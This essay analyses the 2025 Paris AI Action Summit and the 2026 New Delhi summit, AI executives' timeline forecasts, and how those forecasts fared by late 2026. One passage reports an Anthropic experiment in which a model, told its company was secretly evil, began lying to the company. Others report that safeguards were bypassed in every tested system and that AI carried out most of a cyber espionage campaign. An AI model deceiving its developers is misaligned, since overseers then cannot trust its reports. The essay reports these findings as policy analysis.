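The Trump administration took office three weeks before the summit, too late to choose its themes. French working groups had been meeting since the summer of 2024. There was only a little time for American pressure on the wording. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all the EU's member states had agreed to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, five days before Vance spoke. Vance was pleased to find a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the conversations in Paris, which suggests that he was encouraging a change already under way. His presence probably had more effect on what other leaders said that day, because few European politicians wanted to defend regulation in front of him while he was threatening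 to retaliate against it.

DeepSeek's model came out in January 2025, so it cannot have shaped the agenda either, but it did make the French argument more believable. If a Chinese company could come close to the best American models with fewer resources, perhaps a French one could too. Neuillé expected the panic over DeepSeek to help Mistral by raising interest in cheaper, open models. The same news could have supported the opposite conclusion, because cheap, open models of that quality are harder for governments to monitor. Amodei had listed powerful open models among the dangers in 2023.

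Impatience with predictions of catastrophe clearly influenced Bouverot, who was in a position to act on it. Not everyone in the French government shared her view. In May 2024 France and China had issued a joint declaration that addressed existential risks from AI, and on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit, France announced its own AI safety institute, INESIA. Macron seems to have wanted some credit for safety without letting it dominate the summit.

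The remaining influence on the agenda was demand from countries that earlier summits had left out. According to the French government, only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, and 119 took part in none. According to the United Nations, its secretary-general, António Guterres, told the summit that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". India's role as co-chair strengthened this complaint, which accounts for much of the final text.

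The summit only partly met the demand. Of the 58 countries on the Canadian list of signatories, 36 had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration when Britain published it, but 21 of these were EU members that the EU had represented at Bletchley. Only the other 15 were new: Armenia, Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Monaco, Morocco, New Zealand, Norway, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Mexico and New Zealand had already signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. The African Union Commission also signed, but most of the 119 countries that had been absent still were.

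None of these explanations requires the companies to have changed their forecasts, and the companies had not moved them to later dates. Neither the French press kit nor the Paris statement mentions AGI. The host had other interests and planned the summit around them. A government could also take short timelines seriously and conclude that its country should build data centres as fast as it can. Macron's comparison with Stargate may reflect that reasoning, since OpenAI was one of the companies behind the project, but he could equally have been responding to the size of the investment rather than to anyone's prediction about AGI.

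### The case for a broader summit, and the advice against it

The French had good arguments for widening the agenda. The governments of countries like Senegal and Cambodia have no frontier developer to regulate and little use for a debate about when OpenAI should stop training a model. Health data, or models that work in their own languages, may help them much more. If AI becomes as powerful as the companies predict, it will also matter a great deal who owns it, and the French organisers were right that a few private companies were gaining control of a technology on which whole countries would depend. Paris was also the first of these summits to have AI's energy use on its agenda.

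Many critics of Bletchley had asked for something like this. In 2023, more than 100 organisations had told Sunak that he was neglecting people whom AI was already harming. There was less talk of extinction in Paris, but much of the time went to investment, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" there as well.

Velasco and colleagues gave opposing advice in the Oxford Martin memo on the future of the summits, written just before Paris. They described three possible scopes for a summit: only the governance of advanced AI, as at Bletchley; governance plus the opportunities from advanced AI, as in Seoul; or other AI topics as well, as the French chose. They recommended keeping the most capable systems at the centre because no other forum was dedicated to them, whereas the OECD, the G7 and the UN already dealt with AI more generally. They cited the Montreal Protocol,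 the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which they thought had succeeded partly because its subject was so clearly defined.

The memo's contributors also worried that a summit about everything would draw in a much larger group of technology companies and could get caught up in older disputes, such as how to govern social media. Vance's attack on the Digital Services Act came close to what they had feared. But they did not want to exclude other subjects, and acknowledged that a summit only about safety could seem too negative. They proposed a second track, open to many more countries, on how AI could serve the public interest.

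Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and argued for separating the two entirely. He expected a combined summit to produce weak results on every subject, and thought the United States would more readily join a narrow security effort that didn't require broad regulation. That was optimistic in February 2025, when the vice president had just mocked concern about safety in general. But the United States and Britain had most of the leading developers, and a text that neither government signed could do little to influence what those developers built.

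The two-track plan would have required very little of France. The summit already had room for about 100 side events, and France could have added a closed session for the countries with frontier developers without displacing the public-interest platform or the investors. The Paris statement contains no proposals on risk thresholds, and the session would have given ministers a place to finish the ones they had planned in Seoul.

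## How executives responded to Paris

In an Anthropic statement of 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit closed, chief executive Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thanked the French government for bringing companies, researchers and policymakers together, but wanted "greater focus and urgency" given how fast AI was improving.

His complaint depended on a forecast that AI would resemble a new state full of highly intelligent people, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030. The next day, in a public conversation in Paris with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, he described the technology more exactly as a model that could do anything a person can do remotely, including tasks that take months, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. His guess was again 2026 or 2027, according to the transcript in Gee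 (2026), *Letters #314/315*. Later in the conversation he described a much higher level of ability, asking the audience to imagine 10 million people "smarter than any human alive today".

Amodei also said his dates would be on track if AI was making the development of new AI systems 50 to 100 per cent more productive by the end of 2025. If the effect was much smaller, he would lean towards Hassabis's later date. None of the company leaders' forecasts before Bletchley had included a test like this.

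### Three issues for the next summit

Amodei wanted the next summit to prioritise three issues: democratic leadership, security risks and economic disruption. He feared that authoritarian countries would use AI to gain "global military dominance", so he wanted governments to pay more attention to the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. He was also concerned that terrorists might use AI to make weapons and that powerful AI systems might act on their own. He thought AI could bring the largest change to the labour market in history.

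His requests were modest compared with the forecast. He asked governments to enforce openness about the safety plans that companies had promised in Seoul, and to help outside testers and others measure dangerous abilities. He did not ask governments to decide when a company should stop. On jobs, he wanted them to start by collecting data. That week Anthropic had released an index of the tasks people used its models for, and he thought governments could do the same with far greater resources and would later need policies to share the gains.

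A person could worry about jobs without accepting the dates he predicted. In remarks prepared for the summit, Christy Hoffman, who leads the union federation UNI Global Union, said that even modest projections showed AI displacing "many millions" of workers within five years, Axios reported.

Democratic leadership is hard to address alongside the other two issues. China attended the Paris summit and signed its statement, but it was never going to agree that democracies should stay ahead of it. A group of allies could pursue that goal without China, but they would need its cooperation to guard against anyone losing control of a very powerful system. Amodei wanted both goals at the top of one agenda and did not explain how a single meeting could handle them.

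### One forecast, two kinds of hurry

A minister who believes that a country of geniuses will appear in a data centre within two years has very little time to set up tests and decide what to do if a model fails them. She also has a strong reason to want the data centre built in her own country or an ally's, and opened before a rival's. The forecast makes both tasks more urgent but doesn't settle which should come first.

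Vice President Vance could have accepted Amodei's point about democratic leadership with little change, since he had told the summit that the United States would keep its lead in AI. He wanted to keep it partly by regulating less. Amodei used the same lead as one of three arguments. He told the Paris audience that almost every decision he made seemed "balanced on the edge of a knife", because authoritarian countries could win if companies built too slowly, but companies that built too fast might lose control of their systems or help people misuse them.

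His answer was for democracies to slow China down by no longer selling it advanced chips, which would let them stay ahead and still use some of their lead to work on safety. He spelled this out at Davos in January 2026, when he and Hassabis next shared a stage. Without the chips, he said, the race would no longer be between the United States and China but "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. But the lead would make AI safer only if all the companies sharing it used the time carefully, and OpenAI, xAI and Meta had not agreed to slow down.

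### Short timelines and regret

Hassabis shared Amodei's regret, though he put it more gently and expected AGI somewhat later. He defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities and gave it "maybe a 50% chance in five years". As tests of creativity, he asked whether a system could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, and whether it could invent a game as beautiful as Go instead of only playing Go well.

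Hassabis told the Paris audience that he and Amodei did not disagree much, but their forecasts differed more than that suggests. Amodei thought very powerful AI, as he defined it, was almost certain by 2030, while Hassabis thought there was about an even chance that AGI would take longer.

Hassabis was pessimistic about cooperation. "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," he told Axios (2025), in an interview published three days after the summit. He compared it to climate change and said the signs were not good. He was surprised that economists and philosophers were not talking more about life after AGI, "given the relatively short timelines". On stage, he said many people at the summit still saw AI as a very important technology but "just another technology". He thought AI was overhyped in the near term and underrated beyond that. This may help explain why a politician who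 had tried the latest chatbot was not alarmed.

Hassabis and Amodei regretted different things. Hassabis thought a race made AI harder to keep safe. He wanted an international project for the last steps to AGI, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor the riskier projects. Amodei agreed that some authority outside the companies was necessary, but his published statement began with the need to win the race.

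Yoshua Bengio, who had no AI company to promote, also thought the summit had missed its opportunity. He had led the scientific report that the Paris signatories left out of their statement. According to Axios, he wrote on X that the dangers were close enough that world leaders should treat them "much more seriously". The Future of Life Institute went further and urged countries not to sign the statement, according to CSIS.

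Amodei told the Paris audience that leaders had discussed the right questions at Bletchley, and hoped that future summits would "reclaim this mantle". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh drew the same contrast in his commentary for RUSI, writing that Bletchley had taken the companies' aim of building AGI seriously, "at least implicitly". That qualifier is accurate, since the Bletchley Declaration never mentions AGI. Amodei's complaint was mostly that Paris lacked the kind of discussion leaders had at Bletchley.

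He also explained why the conversation was hard to revive. Asked whether governments would act only after a disaster, he said he hoped to persuade them with experiments. In one, Anthropic trained a model to be friendly and then told it that the company was secretly evil, and the model began to lie to the company. In his statement he called Anthropic's research on deception "significant evidence", but on stage he said that people needed evidence ten times stronger. He added that such evidence might not exist, because nobody knew how real the risks were, which a government could have cited as a reason to wait.

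### Short timelines and approval

Sam Altman of OpenAI also expected enormous changes soon, but he liked the mood in Paris. He told Axios that the summit had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul, and that people were excited and thinking, "maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe". OpenAI executives said that in private meetings government leaders talked less about safety than about getting huge data centres built in their countries. This was good news for OpenAI because it was part of the Stargate data-centre project.

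In *Three Observations*, an essay posted just before the summit, Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were "coming into view". He called AGI a weakly defined term and used it to mean a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Amodei was predicting something far more capable. Altman gave no year for AGI in the essay, but he thought that by 2035 it should let anyone command as much intellectual capacity as everyone in the world had in 2025.

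The essay is largely an economic argument for building more. Altman's first observation was that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. If that factor were ten, a developer that spent $1 billion on one step would need $10 billion for the next and $100 billion for the one after. Altman nevertheless saw no reason for the growth in investment to end soon. He observed that the cost of using AI of a given quality was falling about tenfold every year, and he believed that the value of each extra step in intelligence grew faster than exponentially. He supported the claim about cost with OpenAI's own prices, but offered no figures for the claim about value, on which his conclusion depends.

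Altman acknowledged risk and expected some "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety that will be unpopular", but he named none. He also shared Amodei's worry about the economy and suggested that governments might need to step in early to stop owners gaining at workers' expense. One of his ideas was to give everyone on Earth a "compute budget", a share of computing power to use as they liked.

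Sam Altman told European governments in *Le Monde* on 8 February that AI was at the centre of an "existential challenge" for the future of the EU, and that anyone who wanted growth and jobs had to let innovators innovate, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations*. He had signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI in May 2023, but now he described a threat to Europe's competitiveness and presented regulation as part of it. He also praised France for its nuclear power and computing infrastructure.

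OpenAI (2025) had similarly said the day before that it looked forward "in particular" to discussing economic growth. It also promised to keep its Bletchley and Seoul commitments and listed five frontier models for which it had published safety reports since Seoul. It described itself as a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration, but only governments and the EU endorsed the Declaration, and OpenAI had joined the separate testing arrangement.

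In Paris, Altman said he had tried to stop using the term AGI because it "means something different to everybody", according to Business Today's *Paris AI Summit* (2025). He preferred to compare current models with those of two years earlier and "project that forward". He said one of OpenAI's models could already do a "low single-digit percentage" of all economic tasks, a claim that would be hard to check without an agreed list of tasks.

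### Long timelines and approval

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was in Paris that month for the tenth anniversary of the company's research laboratory there. Heise's *Meta's head of AI* reports that he told guests that people who said AGI was close were not exactly lying, but were either wrong or using a very personal definition. At a scientific event in Paris the same month, he objected to the term "AGI" because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* says that he preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, which Meta pronounced like the French word for friend.

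Language models learn by predicting what comes next, and LeCun doubted that this kind of prediction could teach a machine how the physical world works. A 17-year-old learns to drive in hours, he said, while developers still had no car that could drive itself everywhere and no robot as smart as a cat. He concluded that "the future of AI will not be generative AI". If he was right, the spending that Altman and Amodei extrapolated from was going into the wrong kind of system, and both men's predicted dates would be wrong.

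He gave no date of his own. At the summit he said that governments should support open-source AI, which the French organisers were already doing through their public-interest platform. This amounts to approval of the agenda, though not quite a judgement of the summit itself.

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, was more direct. "We need Europeans, and we need the world, to actually adopt the technology faster," he said on stage, according to Axios. His urgency was about winning customers rather than preparing for AGI, which he had dismissed ten months earlier by comparing other executives' fascination with it to religion. He said he was a strong atheist, "so I don't believe in AGI", as Hogg (2024) reported in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*. This is not a timeline, but a minister who believed him would plan much as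 if AGI were fifty years away, because there would be nothing to prepare for.

### No view on timing

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, gave the longest argument for optimism. In his speech of 10 February, *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025), he called AI "the most profound shift of our lifetimes" and predicted a "golden age of innovation". He gave no timeline and did not mention AGI. He talked about cancer research in Paris, flood forecasts and taking his father, who is in his eighties, for a ride in a driverless car.

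Pichai cited some of the same evidence as Altman. He said that the price of processing a million tokens, the fragments of text that models work with, had fallen from four dollars to 13 cents in 18 months. That is about a 31-fold drop, almost exactly what Altman's figure of a tenfold fall per year would give over that time. Altman used the trend to support a forecast for 2035, while Pichai used it to show that AI was becoming affordable rather than to predict where it was heading.

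Pichai asked governments to invest in infrastructure, speed up adoption, keep their rules consistent with one another, and fill gaps in existing laws instead of writing entirely new ones. The risks he named were factual errors, deepfakes, and AI's effects on jobs, energy use and the digital divide. He left out weapons and loss of control. Hassabis, who ran Google's main AI laboratory, was in the audience, and Pichai asked for a round of applause for him. Two days later Hassabis told his own audience that AGI systems might get out of control, so the two Google executives did not describe the risks in the same way.

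### Whether executives changed their minds

Four AI executives had said enough by the time of the Bletchley summit to test whether executives wanted urgency in 2023 and growth in 2025.

| | Forecast in 2023 | Forecast in February 2025 | Policy request in 2023 | Policy request in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI that seems like a well-educated person in two or three years | Nobel-level AI in many fields in 2026 or 2027 | Safety tests during training and before release; tighter security for chips | Enforced openness about safety plans, more measurement, a democratic lead, data on jobs |
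| Hassabis | Human-level AI in "a few years, maybe within a decade" | Even odds of AGI in about five years | An early start on regulation | International rules and institutions |
| Altman | Superintelligence "conceivable" within ten years | AGI "coming into view"; vast effects by 2035 | International inspection of the most powerful projects | More freedom for innovators in Europe |
| LeCun | Machines smarter than people in "years if not decades" | AGI is not close | Protection for open models | Government support for open-source AI |

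Altman fits the claim best. His forecast had, if anything, become more confident, but his main request had changed from inspections to freedom for innovators. Someone could want both inspectors for superintelligence and lighter rules for everyone else, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal had exempted weaker systems. But neither his essay nor his company's summit statement repeated the call for an inspection authority, when dozens of heads of state had gathered to discuss AI.

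Amodei changed in a different way, making a bolder forecast but milder safety requests. He now expected AI to match a Nobel laureate at about the time he had once expected it to converse like a well-educated person. He had said in 2023 that the larger changes would also come within a few years, so he may have held this view for some time and only now put a date on it. In 2023 he had accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, but in Paris he mostly wanted governments to hold companies to their own plans. Perhaps he thought this was the most he could get from the governments there, since the US vice president had just attacked regulation at the summit.

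Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI by about 2030, which was within the range he had given in 2023, and he still wanted international rules in place before it arrived. LeCun had defended open models and doubted short timelines all along.

Pichai and Mensch are harder to judge. Pichai had discussed an international AI agency with Sunak in May 2023, but the reports don't show whether he wanted one. Mensch attended Bletchley, and his rejection of AGI dates from April 2024 or earlier, so there is no sign that he switched to a focus on growth at the Paris summit.

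The evidence that executives in general changed their minds therefore comes largely from one man. The larger change was in which executives' views fit the summit's theme. LeCun, Nick Clegg and Aidan Gomez had already argued against a focus on catastrophe in 2023, at a summit whose host had chosen that focus. In Paris the host wanted investment and adoption, and Pichai and Mensch could speak to that theme from the main stage without changing their views.

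### What the executives said in New Delhi

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. A month earlier, in Davos, Amodei and Hassabis had largely stood by what they said in Paris. Amodei did not think that 2026 or 2027 would "turn out to be that far off", and Hassabis was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to a transcript from the World Economic Forum. Hassabis said it would be better for the world if AI took a little longer, and Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's dates to his own.

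In his New Delhi speech on 19 February, Amodei looked back to Bletchley and predicted that AI would surpass people's cognitive abilities in most areas within a few years, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). He was vaguer in this forecast than he had been in Paris and warmer towards the host, telling the audience that India would have a "central role" in AI's future (Business Today, 2026). According to The Core, Anthropic had opened an office in Bengaluru a few days before, and Amodei said use of its models for coding in India had doubled in recent months.

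Altman's later call for regulation was surprising after his *Le Monde* article. He said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026), and again proposed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thought "true superintelligence" could appear within "a couple of years", whereas in 2023 he had called it conceivable within ten. Because he returned to his earlier request, his emphasis on growth in Paris seems more like a choice of message for Europeans that week than a change of mind.

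Asked about Altman's and Amodei's warnings, Mensch told *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter that they were "mostly distraction tactics" and that extreme risks were "still science fiction". He was more worried that AI assistants would influence how people think and vote, and pointed out that the companies warning of catastrophe owned some of those assistants, according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) noted that he also urged countries to build their own AI infrastructure so that a few giants could not dominate the technology. Mistral would benefit if they did. His worry about elections is serious, but it is no reason to think that the other dangers are imaginary.

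Pichai spoke at the opening ceremony in the same tone he had used in Paris. Google published the speech, Pichai (2026), as *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*.

### Whether New Delhi took up Amodei's three issues

The New Delhi declaration attracted far more support than the Paris statement. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed it, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations, which matches the 88 endorsers in Fortune (2026). But Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, probably because a few signed late.

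Governments could easily sign the New Delhi declaration because they promised almost nothing in it. A revised draft of 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk". The Paris statement had used "risks" once. The adopted text, on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026), opens with a little urgent language. Its signatories call AI "an inflection point" and write that today's choices will shape the world that future generations inherit.

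The draft did not mention democratic leadership, and could not have if China was to sign. It did refer to "democratizing" AI and took note of a charter for its "democratic diffusion", but the negotiators meant giving more countries access to the technology, whatever their form of government. Amodei had wanted democracies to control the supply of chips, which would mean less access for some countries.

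The negotiators wrote that understanding "potential security aspects remains important", but they did not mention weapons, deception or loss of control. Amodei had asked governments to enforce openness about safety plans, but the negotiators recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The adopted declaration calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational". Daily Sabah quotes that sentence, which also appears in the draft.

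Economic disruption came closest to getting the attention Amodei had asked for. The draft covers retraining, AI literacy and a "playbook" on workforce development, which would help workers adapt, but Amodei had also wanted governments to measure AI's effects on jobs and eventually to share out the gains. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), the companies promised in the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments to provide data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic had been doing something similar since the week of the Paris summit.

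Amodei also complained about the New Delhi summit, but about its organisation. In an interview published in June 2026, he called it "extremely disorganised", The Wire (2026) reported. He added that he had nothing against India in particular, and that all international summits with heads of state were like that.

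## How the forecasts compare with events up to late 2026

Several of the forecasts made around the summits had reached their target dates by December 2026. The table lists six in date order, one from the British government's summary of the Bletchley summit and five from company leaders.

| Forecast | What would exist | Due | State of things in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, November 2023 | "Considerably more powerful" models | End of 2024 | During 2024 models overtook biology PhDs on open-ended questions and began to write workable laboratory instructions | Met |
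| Amodei, February 2025 | AI that makes AI development 50 to 100 per cent more productive | End of 2025 | Anthropic had probably reached about this level by autumn 2026 | Probably missed |
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI that can supply the missing steps in a large biological attack ("substantial risk") | July 2026 | Models help novices plan difficult work with viruses, but whether they could supply every missing step is unproven | Partly met |
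| Amodei, August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Models pass professional exams and beat PhDs on some science questions | Met |
| Amodei, February 2025 | AI that matches Nobel laureates in many fields and can do any remote task, even one that takes months | "Possibly" by the end of 2027 | AI has proved major theorems but did poorly in a test of original AI research | Not yet due |
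| Legg, October 2023 | AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically do (50 per cent chance) | 2028 | AI is far better than people at some mental tasks and worse at others | Not yet due |

Amodei made four of the six forecasts in the table because he tied dates to specific abilities more often than his rivals did. Hassabis's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by about 2030 is not yet due either. In February 2025, Altman and LeCun gave no year for AGI, so their forecasts cannot be checked against a date. LeCun had told senators in 2023 that language models reasoned poorly. This was a fair description at the time, but later models have proved famous theorems.

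A forecast can come true without having influenced anyone. British officials left Amodei's biology forecast out of the Bletchley papers, and it partly came true anyway. The forecast about the models of 2024 did determine the timetable for testing at Bletchley, but the evidence for that comes from the summit's documents and doesn't depend on how well the new models performed.

Preparing for a dangerous ability can be the right decision even if the ability does not arrive by the forecast date. Suppose officials in 2023 had seen a one-in-five chance that it would arrive by 2026. If it did not, their estimate could still have been right, and their tests would be ready if the ability came later. Whether the preparation was worth its cost depends on the odds and the possible harm, as officials could judge them in 2023. The institute Britain set up to prepare for dangerous models has also produced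 much of the evidence on whether the forecasts came true.

### Biology and cyberattacks

In 2023 British officials could not tell whether AI gave an attacker more help than a web search. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, provides much of the answer. Researchers had non-experts write instructions for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing live virus. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher for those who used leading AI models than for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

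If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would mean that about 54 per cent of the AI group succeeded. That would be a large effect, but it is about 2.7 times as many people, not 4.7 times. The institute also found that models were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping people work out what had gone wrong in an experiment. Anthropic's biosecurity specialists had thought this kind of knowledge was hard to find on Google.

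But a large attack takes more than written instructions for one procedure. In 2025, models still struggled to design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. They could find the right sequences online but might join them in the wrong order. Amodei's forecast was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing, but the public evidence does not show that a model could fill in every gap.

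The British government made a stronger claim in 2026. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* states that AI systems crossed "critical thresholds" in 2025 and had been found to substantially increase the risk of severe misuse. It cites Anthropic's announcement of its Level 3 safeguards, which Anthropic had added as a precaution without establishing that the risk was high. The report thus presents a company's precaution as a finding, although officials had warned ministers in 2023 about the companies' commercial interest in making AI sound powerful.

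Safeguards may partly explain why a dangerous ability does not lead to an attack, but the AI Security Institute found a way around them in every system it tested. One model did take 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. The institute also cites estimates that open models, whose users can remove the safeguards, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A company that protects its own model well may therefore delay misuse by less than a year.

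Misuse is better documented in cyberattacks. In early 2024 models completed just over 10 per cent of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by 2025 they completed about half. That year the institute tested the first model that could do tasks normally requiring more than ten years of experience. According to the Government Office for Science, Anthropic reported in 2025 that AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of a Chinese cyber espionage campaign. None of the company leaders had given a date for such attacks before Bletchley, although the governments there named cybersecurity as a special concern.

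### Nobel-level work

Amodei's best-known forecast has about a year left, and mathematics is the strongest evidence in its favour. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, made with AI, appeared the same month. Anyone who had done this work alone would be among the great mathematicians, so in this one field AI has plausibly passed the level Amodei described.

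But he said "many fields", and mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. Biology experiments take weeks and give ambiguous results, and nobody can mark a business strategy automatically. An AI's success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of its ability in those fields than a person's would be.

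Even in AI research, where experiments run on computers, the results are mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the agents' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. The result is early and covers only one method, and stronger models have come out since, but the test required the kind of originality that Amodei's forecast depends on.

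The part of his definition about tasks that take months will be hard to check. METR measures models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, or two working days, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR was still having trouble with measurement in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was becoming more difficult. If someone announces at the end of 2027 that a model can do months of work alone, there may be no accepted test of that claim.

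The forecast about conversation was much easier to meet. By 2026, models could pass exams in law and medicine, as the Government Office for Science notes, and few people would now doubt that a model could pass for a well-educated person in an hour-long conversation. Amodei had usefully cautioned in 2023 that such a model might not change how the economy works.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

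The productivity gain that Amodei expected by the end of 2025 was his own early check on his dates for Nobel-level AI.

The closest thing to an outside measurement came almost a year after that deadline. A METR team examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On those figures, AI would have made development roughly 80 per cent faster, well within Amodei's range. But METR thought that other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, so he seems to have missed his checkpoint by some months.

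That verdict is uncertain, because the pace of improvement is not the same as the productivity of developers. If Anthropic's researchers write code twice as fast but still wait as long for chips to run their experiments, their models will improve less than twice as fast. METR's estimate of the pace also varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that 40 per cent gain, its effect is about 32 per cent, which is below Amodei's range even in autumn 2026.

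Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Officials faced a similar problem in 2023, when Anthropic kept the details of its biology study private. This time, an outside group has seen the evidence and could publish its own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

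Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure had been under 1 per cent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Even if the ratings are accurate, Claude leading a quarter of the work would not necessarily make the company a quarter faster, because the remaining tasks may limit the overall pace.

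Google DeepMind's experience suggests that this happens. In October 2026 it reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

The laboratory's chief soon sounded more enthusiastic. According to FutureSearch's *Gemini 4 frontier and Hassabis forecasts*, Koray Kavukcuoglu now holds that job, and Hassabis became chief scientist and DeepMind chair around the time of an August reorganisation. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that on 29 November Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026) notes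 in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not claim the process could run without people.

The October report is better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's statement, because it contains measurements and because a company has little reason to exaggerate a finding of "no significant speed-up". Kavukcuoglu may have been describing gains too recent to appear in the October figures. But he was also explaining why Google had released four models in five weeks, and a company can release models more often without making them improve any faster.

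### What outside forecasters expect

People outside the companies still expect human-level AI much later than the companies do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, as well as superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

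Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80 per cent likely. Combining the experts' medians gives a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. These figures are approximate, but they suggest that the headline year makes the panel sound more confident of AGI than it is.

The panel was also predicting something more demanding than Legg's AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks. It could therefore fail by falling short in a single occupation, such as head teacher, even if it had won several Nobel Prizes. It also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and more than half the panel had to agree that it existed.

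The definitions cannot explain the whole gap, though. An earlier paper on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

Outside forecasters expected AI to reach some nearer milestones later than it did. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) acknowledged. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

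The 2026 panel had similar trouble with a forecast for the end of the year. The median expert predicted that AI would by then complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability. METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. The experts also expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. If task length doubles only every seven months, a rate that the Government Office for Science quotes, models will reach eight hours early in 2027.

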